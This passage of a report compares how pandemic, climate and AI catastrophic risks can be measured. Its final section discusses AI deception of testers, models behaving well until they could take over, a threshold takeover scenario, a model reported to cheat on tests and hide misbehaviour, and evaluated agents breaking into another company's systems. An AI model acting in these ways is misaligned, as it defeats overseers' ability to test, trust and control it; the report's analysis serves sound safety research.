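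After a further adjustment for national income, a score five points higher was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. This result is a little fragile, because the overall index's p-value after that adjustment is 0.0015, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.0009. They set a strict threshold because they tested 57 measures, and some could have appeared significant by chance. Risk environment passes the threshold easily.

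The choice of mortality estimates makes a bigger difference. When Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths estimated by the WHO or The Economist, the link between the overall index and mortality disappeared. Only the risk environment score was still associated with fewer deaths. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. It is hard to tell which are right, because almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and many in Asia lack adequate death records. All three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. If a model predicts deaths partly from something that resembles preparedness, such as the quality of health care, some of the correlation between the index and mortality comes from the model.

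Some of the eight researchers also had a stake in the answer. Three worked at NTI, and two at Brown University, which had become a partner in the index. They still published the unfavorable result. The publicity was less careful. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* quotes an NTI vice president on the "clear evidence of the immense value" of preparedness.

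### Wealth, islands and better death records

Later work supports the idea that incomplete death counts and differences in age hid a relationship between preparedness and deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries 300 days after their first case. A 10% higher index score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for incomplete data, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, with 10% fewer, though this last figure is only just distinguishable from zero. Higher scores on the Joint External Evaluation were also associated with fewer deaths.

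Including islands had also obscured part of the relationship. Islands score slightly below average on the index, but many kept the virus out by closing their borders, and their age-adjusted excess mortality was well under half that of other places. When researchers analysed 145 non-island countries and territories separately, the correlation strengthened to −0.53. Among 49 islands it was −0.17, which was not distinguishable from zero. These mortality figures came from IHME's Global Burden of Disease study, so the island result doesn't settle the dispute over whose estimates to believe.

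Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided that dispute in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by including only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores again went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was mostly no longer significant when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. Advanced economies averaged about 58 on the index and emerging ones about 47, so much of the original correlation could reflect the difference between rich and poorer countries. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, and few of the 59 were poor. The study is good evidence against expecting a country to have fewer deaths than similar countries because it scored higher, but it doesn't prove that preparedness is useless.

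Another of Ledesma's results suggests that the index partly measures wealth. Countries with better biosecurity scores, which cover measures such as the safe storage of dangerous pathogens, had lower COVID-19 mortality, with a correlation of −0.28. But how securely Peru stores pathogens, for example, can hardly have affected how many Peruvians died of a virus that came from abroad. After the adjustment for income, the correlation was no longer significant.

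### "They were never meant to predict"

Defenders reply that the scores were not designed to predict pandemic outcomes. Governments have promised under the International Health Regulations to build certain capacities, and WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* states that the purpose of its scores is to measure progress towards them. The scores also show donors where the gaps are. They argue that a laboratory network is necessary even though it will not save a country with reckless leaders, and that countries can hold one another to account for having laboratories but not for having good leaders or trusting citizens. Defenders add that prediction is a fair test only where the relationship between causes and effects is reasonably stable, and that pandemics are too complicated for that.

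This is a good defence of using the scores to check whether governments keep their promises, but not of using them to measure risk. Finding gaps helps prevent deaths only if closing them saves lives, which is a claim about outcomes. Norwegian inspectors were good at finding defects in cars, but fixing them had no measurable effect on accidents. The claim that the capacities are necessary also needs evidence, and Vietnam's early success with a middling score counts against it, at least for the capacities as scored.

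Publishers of the scores do not always keep to the modest interpretation either. Africa Health Security Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), a new regional version of the index, says that it measures capacities and does not predict outcomes, but the same section opens by saying that most countries with higher scores had lower mortality in the pandemic. The press release, Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), describes the continent as "nearly 30% more prepared" than five years ago, based on a rise in the average score from 32.4 to 41.5. Under the index's method, scores are relative, so a 28% higher score does not mean 28% more preparedness.

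### What changed after COVID-19

The WHO revised its evaluation after the pandemic and now uses a third edition. The global index has had no new edition since 2021, according to the GHS Index website. But its experts proposed changes in 2023, and 38 of those changes are in the framework for the 2026 Africa index, which has 190 questions and covers 54 countries.

Its results show why the weighting of categories matters. Between 2021 and 2026, the African average for detection and reporting rose by 20 points, while risk environment fell by 1.7. Risk environment was the only category linked to lower mortality whichever death estimates Ledesma and colleagues used. Jang and colleagues found that detection also mattered in 2021, so the overall rise may be meaningful. But a single total lets a gain in laboratories offset a loss in the quality of government, and the evidence from COVID-19 gives little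 reason to think the gain would prevent as many deaths as the loss would cause.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), a watchdog convened by the WHO and the World Bank, made measurement one of its three main recommendations in *The New Face of Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). Its 2026 report concluded that "the world is not safer from pandemics", according to ETV Bharat's *Global Watchdog GPMB Declares That Next Outbreak Is Inevitable* (2026). One reason it gave was that vaccines took about 24 months to reach poor countries affected by mpox, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. That delay is closer to an outcome than any checklist is.

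### How often pandemics happen, and who might cause one

Pandemic specialists can also estimate risk without a preparedness score, by counting past outbreaks. Five respiratory pandemics since 1918 have each killed at least 100,000 people: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. That is about one every 22 years. This count omits the 1977 flu, which may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Two of the five killed more than 10 million people, a rate of roughly 1.8% a year, but with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6.6%.

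Together these rates form a rough frequency distribution, in which larger pandemics are rarer. *A novel geo-hierarchical population mobility model for spatial spreading of resurgent epidemics* found a similar shape within single diseases such as flu and measles, with many small outbreaks and a few big ones. Extending the curve to sizes nobody has seen is risky. In the count above, the rate fell by a factor of 2.5 as the death toll rose a hundredfold, from 100,000 to 10 million. If it fell by the same factor over the next hundredfold increase, a pandemic that killed a billion people would come about every 140 years. No known pandemic has killed that many, and five events are too few to show whether the pattern continues that far. Longer records help only a little. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* grades 2,500 years of epidemic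 records by their consequences, but old chronicles are a poor source of death tolls.

The rate may also be changing. The WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*. Some of the increase could come from better detection, the same problem that undermined the early COVID-19 studies.

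None of this gives the chance of a deliberately engineered pandemic. An attacker might choose a pathogen because a country lacks a vaccine for it, whereas natural outbreaks involve no such choice. There is no series of engineered pandemics to count, and the biological attacks on record are poor substitutes. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, but anthrax does not spread from person to person. States can also hide biological weapons programs, as the Soviet Union did.

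COVID-19 tested some capacities that would matter in an engineered pandemic, such as contact tracing and vaccine distribution, but not whether safeguards would stop someone from making the pathogen. The relevant part of the index covers oversight of dual-use research, which is research that could help someone cause harm as well as prevent it. Its correlation with COVID-19 mortality was −0.12 and not significant, but a strong correlation would have been no more informative, because a country's COVID-19 deaths don't depend on how well it oversees its own laboratories. The African average for this indicator in 2026 was 1.9 out of 100, which is a good reason to worry about oversight, but nobody knows how much raising it to 50 would reduce the risk.

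### Preparedness scores on the four tests

Researchers can test preparedness scores against pandemics less severe than the worst case, including very large ones like COVID-19. This is an advantage over warhead counts, even though the COVID-19 results were mixed and took three years of argument about how to count deaths. The advantage mostly disappears for engineered pandemics.

Scientists have good causal models of parts of the problem. They know that vaccines prevent deaths and roughly how isolating cases slows an epidemic. But they have no tested model linking a country's preparedness score to its deaths, because deaths also depend on leaders and public trust. The link between scores and deaths isn't very stable either. Jang and colleagues found it in 2020 and 2021 but not from 2022 to 2024, although by then there was much less excess mortality to explain. A different pathogen could also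 favour different countries.

Governments react to the scores, as the publishers intend. Some reactions make people safer, such as training more epidemiologists. But the index relies on public documents, so a government can gain points by publishing a plan it never rehearses. Ratings of AI companies' safety practices may have the same weakness. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54 in five years, but the increase alone doesn't show how much safer its laboratories became. Publishing the scores to help governments close gaps also lets attackers see those gaps.

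## Does global temperature measure the risk of climate catastrophe?

Climate scientists can see whether the danger is growing before a catastrophe happens, because they measure the planet's temperature every month and have a well-tested theory of why it is rising. Climate change is therefore the hardest case for the view that all catastrophic-risk fields are equally unable to measure their risk. But temperature could still be a poor guide to the worst outcomes, which also depend on how sensitive the climate turns out to be and how societies cope.

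### From emissions to damage

People emit carbon dioxide by burning fuel and clearing forests. The gas builds up in the air, traps heat and raises temperatures, and the warming leads to damage such as floods, failed harvests and deaths. In this report's terms, emissions are an input measure, concentration and temperature are state measures, and deaths are an outcome metric. The evidence for each step in this chain comes from a different mix of measurement and modelling.

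Researchers estimate emissions mainly from records of fuel use, farming and land clearance. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that greenhouse gas emissions totalled 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Methane and other gases are counted as the amount of carbon dioxide with a similar warming effect. The total could be off by 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). It is about 0.16 billion tonnes below the 2024 figure, and UNEP says it cannot tell from this whether emissions fell.

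Scientists measure the concentration of carbon dioxide much more precisely, by sampling the air. It rose from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to 426.8 (±0.2) in 2025, according to Pan (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate that land and oceans have absorbed a nearly constant share of each year's emissions, about 56%, for six decades. Their *Summary for Policymakers* condenses the latest physical science assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 2021.

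Temperature readings alone don't show how much of a change people caused and how much was natural. To estimate this, scientists run climate models with and without human emissions and compare the results with the temperature record. Allan and colleagues attribute about 1.07°C of warming to people by 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C.

Damage is the hardest part of climate risk to estimate. Europe's heatwaves, drought and wildfires in 2026 led to more than 30,000 excess deaths, according to preliminary estimates in The New Indian Express' *2026 to be one of four warmest years on record* (2026). As with COVID-19, estimating excess deaths requires a model, and estimating how many were due to climate change requires another. Projections of future damage vary widely. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated in 2015 that unchecked warming, of perhaps 4°C, would cost about 23% of world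 income by 2100. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2017 that 3°C of warming would cost about 2% and 6°C about 8.5%.

### What cutting 100 billion tonnes would do

The links from emissions to temperature combine into one simple rule. Warming rises almost in a straight line with all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C:

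warming avoided = 0.45°C × (billion tonnes not emitted ÷ 1,000).

If governments cut carbon dioxide emissions by 100 billion tonnes, they avoid 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045°C of warming, or between 0.027°C and 0.063°C using the likely range. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so 100 billion tonnes is a little over two years of emissions at that rate. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) quotes UNEP's rule of thumb that 200 billion tonnes add around 0.1°C to peak warming. The formula gives 0.09°C for the same amount.

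Warming is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects about cancel out. Each extra tonne traps a bit less heat than the one before, because the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs much of the same radiation. But the oceans also become less able to take up carbon and heat as both accumulate.

The formula fits the past well. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1850 to 2019, which implies 1.08°C of warming, almost exactly the 1.07°C attributed to human activity. But the close match depends on warming from methane and other greenhouse gases roughly balancing cooling from particle pollution. Scientists also used past warming to help estimate the 0.45°C, so the past isn't an independent test of it.

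Allan and colleagues warn that there is limited evidence for applying the formula once people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. UNEP's plan for getting back to 1.5°C after overshooting it involves removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century.

An official deciding whether to close a coal plant can use its emissions to estimate beforehand how much warming the closure would avoid. Training compute, like emissions, is an input measure, but no comparable formula links it or any other AI measure to harm.

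The official needs the formula because global temperature responds too slowly to changes in emissions. If the world followed a low-emissions path instead of a high-emissions one, the difference in temperature trends would take around 20 years to stand out from natural variability. The fall in emissions during the 2020 lockdowns had no detectable effect on the climate. Climate policy therefore also relies on a proxy in the short run, but 20 years is much shorter than the centuries needed to judge a nuclear treaty by its results.

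### Forecasts made before the warming

Climate models reproduce past warming well. In the latest generation, the average simulated temperature change is within 0.2°C of observations for most of the period since 1850, according to Allan and colleagues. But modellers already knew those temperatures when they built the models, so forecasts published before the warming happened are a stricter test.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched. Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about emissions, which depend more on economics and politics than on climate physics. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, overestimated the rate of warming largely because it assumed more methane and ozone-depleting gases than the atmosphere ended up containing.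 When the study allowed for errors of this kind, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 was also a natural experiment. Hansen and others then predicted that its haze would cool the planet by about half a degree for a year or two, and it did.

These checks also revealed errors. Some of the latest models simulate more past warming than was observed, and the latest models as a group are more sensitive to carbon dioxide than other evidence suggests, mainly because of how they treat clouds. The IPCC responded by using observed warming to constrain its temperature projections for the first time.

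### The newest figures

The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reports that the global average temperature from January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level. Pan reports that Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, puts the chance that the full year will exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did, at more than 99%. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, but that limit refers to the average over decades. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, can contribute a lot to a single hot year, and a very strong one is under way. UNEP now says that the long-term average will also pass 1.5°C.

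The Global Carbon Project expects carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. It still expects total emissions to rise slightly because of peat fires and forest damage. The world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 depend on accounting as well as physics. Both its 2025 and 2026 reports project 2.8°C under current policies. Assuming countries keep their pledges, the 2026 report projects 2.6°C, up from 2.3–2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Anne Olhoff, a co-author, said in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* that the outlook got worse because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards.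 The year before, the projection had fallen by about 0.3°C, but 0.1°C of that came from a change of method.

The "emissions gap" is the difference between what countries have pledged and what a temperature goal requires. For 2035, it is 6 billion tonnes for staying below 2°C and 16 billion for the path to 1.5°C with the least overshoot, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of UNEP's text. The 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes if measured against the path used in the 2025 report. UNEP had good reason to drop that path, because it assumed cuts starting in 2020. But anyone who compared only the headline gaps might think the world had made progress.

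### How sensitive is the climate?

Climate sensitivity is the main uncertainty about how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Its standard measure is how much the planet would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range (at least a two-in-three chance) of 2.5°C to 4°C. Their very likely range (at least a nine-in-ten chance) is 2°C to 5°C, so its upper limit is twice as far from the best estimate as its lower limit.

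An example with invented numbers shows why the upper end matters so much. Suppose carbon dioxide doubles, and there is a 90% chance that the sensitivity is 3°C and a 10% chance that it is 5°C. Suppose also that the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 after 3°C of warming and 1 in 20 after 5°C. The total risk is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about 0.6%. The less likely case contributes 85% of it. If new research halved the chance of the higher sensitivity, average expected warming would fall only from 3.2°C to 3.1°C, but the risk of catastrophe would fall by about 40%. Someone who followed only the average would miss most of the good news.

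Scientists can't determine climate sensitivity from past warming alone, because they don't know exactly how much pollution particles have cooled the planet. The cooling is between zero and 0.8°C, according to Allan and colleagues. The stronger it was, the more greenhouse warming it offset, and the higher the sensitivity must be to explain the warming observed so far. Other evidence, such as studies of clouds and ancient climates, narrows the range of possible sensitivities, but scientists can't yet rule out the highest values.

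A global average can also miss an abrupt change. For example, the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards could collapse, which would dry Europe and weaken the African and Asian monsoons. Allan and colleagues have only medium confidence that the currents won't collapse before 2100. A collapse would cool some regions and warm others, so the average might change little.

### The "Climate Endgame" dispute

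In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers have neglected the worst cases. They cited evidence that IPCC reports give warming of 3°C or more less attention than its probability deserves. They attributed this partly to the Paris Agreement, which had drawn research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly to the fact that climate scientists tend to be cautious about dramatic claims. They wanted studies of how warming could cause mass deaths through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and how one such disaster could set off others. They also called for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

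Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied later that year in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They objected that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, and so gives extreme futures too much attention rather than too little. Kemp and colleagues responded that catastrophic risks were still plausible and neglected.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as studying a catastrophe. A researcher who estimates maize yields under very high emissions has used an extreme scenario, but hasn't asked whether the lost maize would lead to famine or war. There could easily be too many studies like this and too few of how such losses might lead to famine or war.

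Emissions trends have so far supported the critics. The world was on course for around 4°C of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and is now on course for 2.8°C under current policies. But the same emissions could cause more than 2.8°C of warming if the climate is more sensitive than that projection assumes. Nobody knows how likely 3°C or 4°C would be to cause a global catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues offered no tested estimate, and their critics also lack tested grounds for thinking the probability is negligible.

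### Ordinary warming and the tail on the four tests

Ordinary warming easily passes the first test, since scientists can check their projections against more than a degree of warming and the effects of a volcano. Projections of catastrophic outcomes are much harder to check. A heatwave that kills thousands of people provides little evidence about whether several large harvests would fail at once, or whether governments would then fight over food. History can't provide that evidence either, because the planet last stayed 2.5°C or more above its pre-industrial temperature over 3 million years ago, long before human societies existed.

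The causal model linking emissions to catastrophe is also strong only in its early steps. Scientists have tested the physics that connects emissions to temperature, and they understand reasonably well how warming makes heatwaves and heavy rain more intense. But nobody has a tested model of how 4°C of warming might cause a state to collapse, let alone many.

The relationship between emissions and temperature has been stable since 1850, and scientists expect it to stay roughly the same as long as people keep adding carbon dioxide. The relationship between temperature and deaths is less stable even for ordinary warming, because people buy air conditioners and cities set up heat warnings. In extreme cases, an abrupt change such as the collapse of the Atlantic currents could mean that the past relationship no longer holds at all.

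Climate differs most from nuclear war and engineered pandemics on the fourth test, because the climate doesn't behave differently when scientists measure it. Governments do react to measurement, and may prefer whichever baseline makes them look best, but under-reporting emissions does not change the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which other countries can measure. The climate is equally unaffected by measurement whether warming is ordinary or catastrophic, although the people living through either can act strategically and change their behavior when observed.

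## Why might AI risk be harder to measure in principle?

Unlike the climate, an AI model may behave differently when someone tests it, and each new generation of models can do things that the last one could not. Some researchers conclude that AI risk is harder to measure in principle, however hard people try. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A proxy is informative only while its link to the harm holds.
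2. For AI, that link can break each time systems reach a new level of ability.
3. The level that matters most is the one at which AI systems could overpower people, and nobody can safely run such a system to find out whether the link has held.
4. So nobody can trust today's proxies at that level.

If the argument is right, more data from weaker systems will never close the gap, and AI safety differs in kind from other catastrophic-risk fields. As it stands, though, the argument also applies to some of those fields. The link might break in a world 4°C warmer, and nobody can safely test a nuclear war. To set AI apart, proponents have to show that the link is especially likely to break exactly where failure would be fatal, or that nobody would notice the break beforehand.

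### Why AI tests aren't like crash tests

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes four problems that could make a good result on an AI safety test misleading. He wishes AI safety worked more like car safety. Engineers crash cars on purpose, and the results are a good though imperfect guide to what will happen on the road. Drivers then try the cars somewhere quiet. If a fault still gets through, the usual worst case is a few accidents and a recall.

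He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while officials were disqualifying many of his rivals for doping. Investigators later found that he had doped too, and had hidden it better. Suppose developers catch their models deceiving people, change the training, and then catch fewer deceptions. The drop could mean that the models have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch them.

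The King Lear problem concerns what a system will do once it has power. Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him as soon as he has given it up. An AI system might likewise behave well as long as people can modify it or shut it down. Testing what it would do with a real chance to take control would require giving it that chance.

The lab mice problem is that today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so studying them is like studying human medicine on mice alone. Karnofsky thought this problem was temporary, and it has already eased. In 2022 he knew of few systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. This gives researchers a real case to study.

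His last problem, "first contact", concerns systems far more capable than people. They might reason with concepts that no human could follow, or cooperate so well with each other that using one to supervise another would be hopeless. Methods that had worked on human-like systems could then fail without any visible sign. Karnofsky didn't claim to know how likely this is, and he was unsympathetic to people who are very confident either way.

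Better detection could ease the Armstrong problem, as it eventually did in cycling. The King Lear problem supports the argument for a difference in kind much more strongly, because no better test would make it safe to give AI real power as an experiment.

### When trial and error stops working

Most engineers build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), argued that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. The two reasons usually given for why it might fail are a sudden jump in ability, which leaves no time for a second attempt, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive. Wentworth thought the loop could also fail in duller and more robust ways.

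One difficulty is that people reward the absence of visible problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop the program from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this common training method, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards higher ratings. It removes faults that the raters notice, but it also favours outputs whose faults they regularly miss. This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive the raters and little ability.

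The loop can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works perfectly, and its owner shares it online without having asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. No test of the generator would have prompted the owner to ask. In a historical case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use.

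Leaded petrol also shows that this failure isn't peculiar to AI. Governments discovered the harm and phased the petrol out because enough people remained alive and well to study it. An AI failure would differ if the harm were so large or so fast that nobody could correct it. Wentworth's examples of hidden problems don't show that this will happen, and he didn't mean them to. He is arguing about where researchers should direct their effort to reduce the risk of extinction, and he doesn't estimate how often trial and error will fail.

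### Before and after

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to explain why the link would break when it matters most. In the central passage, which Adler quotes in a review of the book, they divide AI development into two periods. In the earlier period, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the later period, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work on the first attempt in the later one.

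In online material that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. You could first make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up and refuse him the job. If he had the army behind him, he would have options he lacked in the trial. Similarly, a weak AI system has no realistic chance of taking over, whereas a strong one does. The increase in power that makes failure fatal also changes what the system could gain by misbehaving, so its behavior in earlier tests may not predict what it does later.

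Good behaviour in tests may still carry over to real use. One commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ somewhat between a test and real use, but the differences may not matter. Another commenter thought it obvious that they do matter for AI, but admitted to having little more than an intuition.

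Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objected to the sharp line between before and after. He expects a long series of models from several companies, each with slightly more capability and responsibility than the last. In the analogy, Bob would become mayor of a real town and then governor of a province. The models could surprise everyone at the end only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. If AI development ends badly, he thinks people will have failed to act on many increasingly serious warnings.

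A commenter in the same discussion described a case where Barak's warnings would be of little use. Suppose AI systems can reliably conceal their aims above some level of ability, X, but could take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study concealment only in systems below X, which are bad at it, but their safeguards would have to work all the way up to Y. If X and Y are close together, or if X is higher than Y, Barak is right and there will be plenty of failed attempts to learn from. Nobody knows where either level is. Barak replied that researchers can still learn useful things from current and upcoming models, even if they learn that the problem is getting worse.

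Another commenter compared the situation to a repeated game that people can lose only once. Aligning one very powerful system would not guarantee success with the next, smarter one, so even a run of successes after the gap would leave the same question open. A December 2025 review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged the book's thesis unproven and listed what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system as one of the open questions.

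Yudkowsky and Soares accept that getting it right the first time is possible. Engineers cannot repair space probes after launch, but some probes work anyway because the engineers have robust tools and strong predictive theories. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI researchers lack both. If they are right, more behavioural tests of weak systems will never be enough, but a good theory of how AI systems think might be. The gap would then be extremely wide, and perhaps too wide to close in time, but not impossible to close in principle.

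### Tests that wear out

There is good evidence that measures of AI ability stop working as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50%, according to the revised paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

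That score comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its work. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that used features designed by OpenAI. The result therefore depends partly on software outside the model, and a test of the model alone could miss what someone else later gets it to do.

A test that has become too easy is much less worrying than a misleading one. When models score close to 100%, everybody can see that the test has reached its limit, and researchers can write a harder one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to climbing a mountain and reaching a false summit. Writing harder tests takes time and money, so the problem is one of degree.

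METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in a more interesting way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR therefore had to decide what to do with the tasks on which it had caught the model cheating, and the answer depended almost entirely on that choice:

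| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. One problem is that METR's collection has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026). Adding longer tasks would fix that, but the cheating is harder to fix. METR wanted to measure what the model could do, but the result also depended on what the model was inclined to do. METR detected the cheating, but if it had missed it, it would have counted those tasks as successes and had no way to know how much of the result was genuine.

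Although its own measurement failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and so assumed that progress is fairly smooth.

### Does smooth progress help?

That assumption has a decent record. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores for OpenAI's best model of 142.3 in December 2024 and 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

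This supports part of Barak's case. If ability rises steadily, there will be intermediate models to study, and a developer can make a reasonable guess about how capable the next one will be. But particular abilities can jump while the average rises steadily. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost nothing to 62.7% in under six months, while Epoch's index stayed close to its trend. Nobody knows which abilities would matter most in an attempt to take control, or whether those will improve gradually.

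The index also measures only ability, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes from propensity, or what a system tends to do. Evidence that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it would attempt it. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's post illustrated how a steady rise in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. In the example, an AI system's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system will try only once it believes the chance has reached 23%. It therefore behaves well for 22 days and tries to take over on day 23.

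The commenter then supposed that the developer could fool the system into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The system would make its attempt on day 18, when its real chance of success was 18%. If the attempt failed, the developer would have an early example to study, though the commenter wasn't sure what experiments to run on it. The scenario is simplified, since real AI systems may not use a threshold, but it shows why researchers would need a trend in propensity to judge whether alignment will carry over to the next level of capability. They can learn almost nothing about that from a trend in capability alone.

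Barak believes such a trend exists. He expects the propensity to pursue hidden goals to change gradually from one model to the next, and to be observable well before models are dangerous enough to take over. This is a reasonable guess, and researchers can check it on each new generation. It is also the most disputed assumption, so the steadiness of Epoch's index cannot support it.

### AI as normal technology

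Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that the risk comes mainly from how people deploy AI, and much less from properties of the model. Whether writing a persuasive email is harmful, for instance, depends on whether the email is for marketing or fraud, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish the two. The best defences against fraudulent email are filters and security training. Other safety engineering tools also work regardless of what a model is like inside. Engineers can give software access only to what it needs, or install circuit breakers that stop a system when it exceeds a set limit, which they can test by tripping them.

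Narayanan and Kapoor respond similarly to concerns about deception, which they consider an important engineering problem that developers already include in safety evaluations. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical jobs before anyone gives it consequential work. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would not be trusted to run a factory.

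This process would weed out careless and over-literal systems, but not a patient one that behaves well until it has power, as Lear's daughters did. Narayanan and Kapoor have other defences, including examining a system's internals, but much of their confidence comes from their prediction that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If they are right, the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call "after" may never come, and nobody would need to measure anything in it. The two sides disagree mostly about how powerful AI will become, and less about measurement.

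The essay also gives an example of a link breaking in an ordinary product. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the sepsis. Researchers could discover the failure because hospitals treat enough sepsis patients to measure how often the tool misses them.

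A later incident somewhat weakens the essay's division between development and deployment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so serious harm to outsiders can begin during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's tools still apply, since the right response is presumably better containment, but a developer would need them long before releasing a product.

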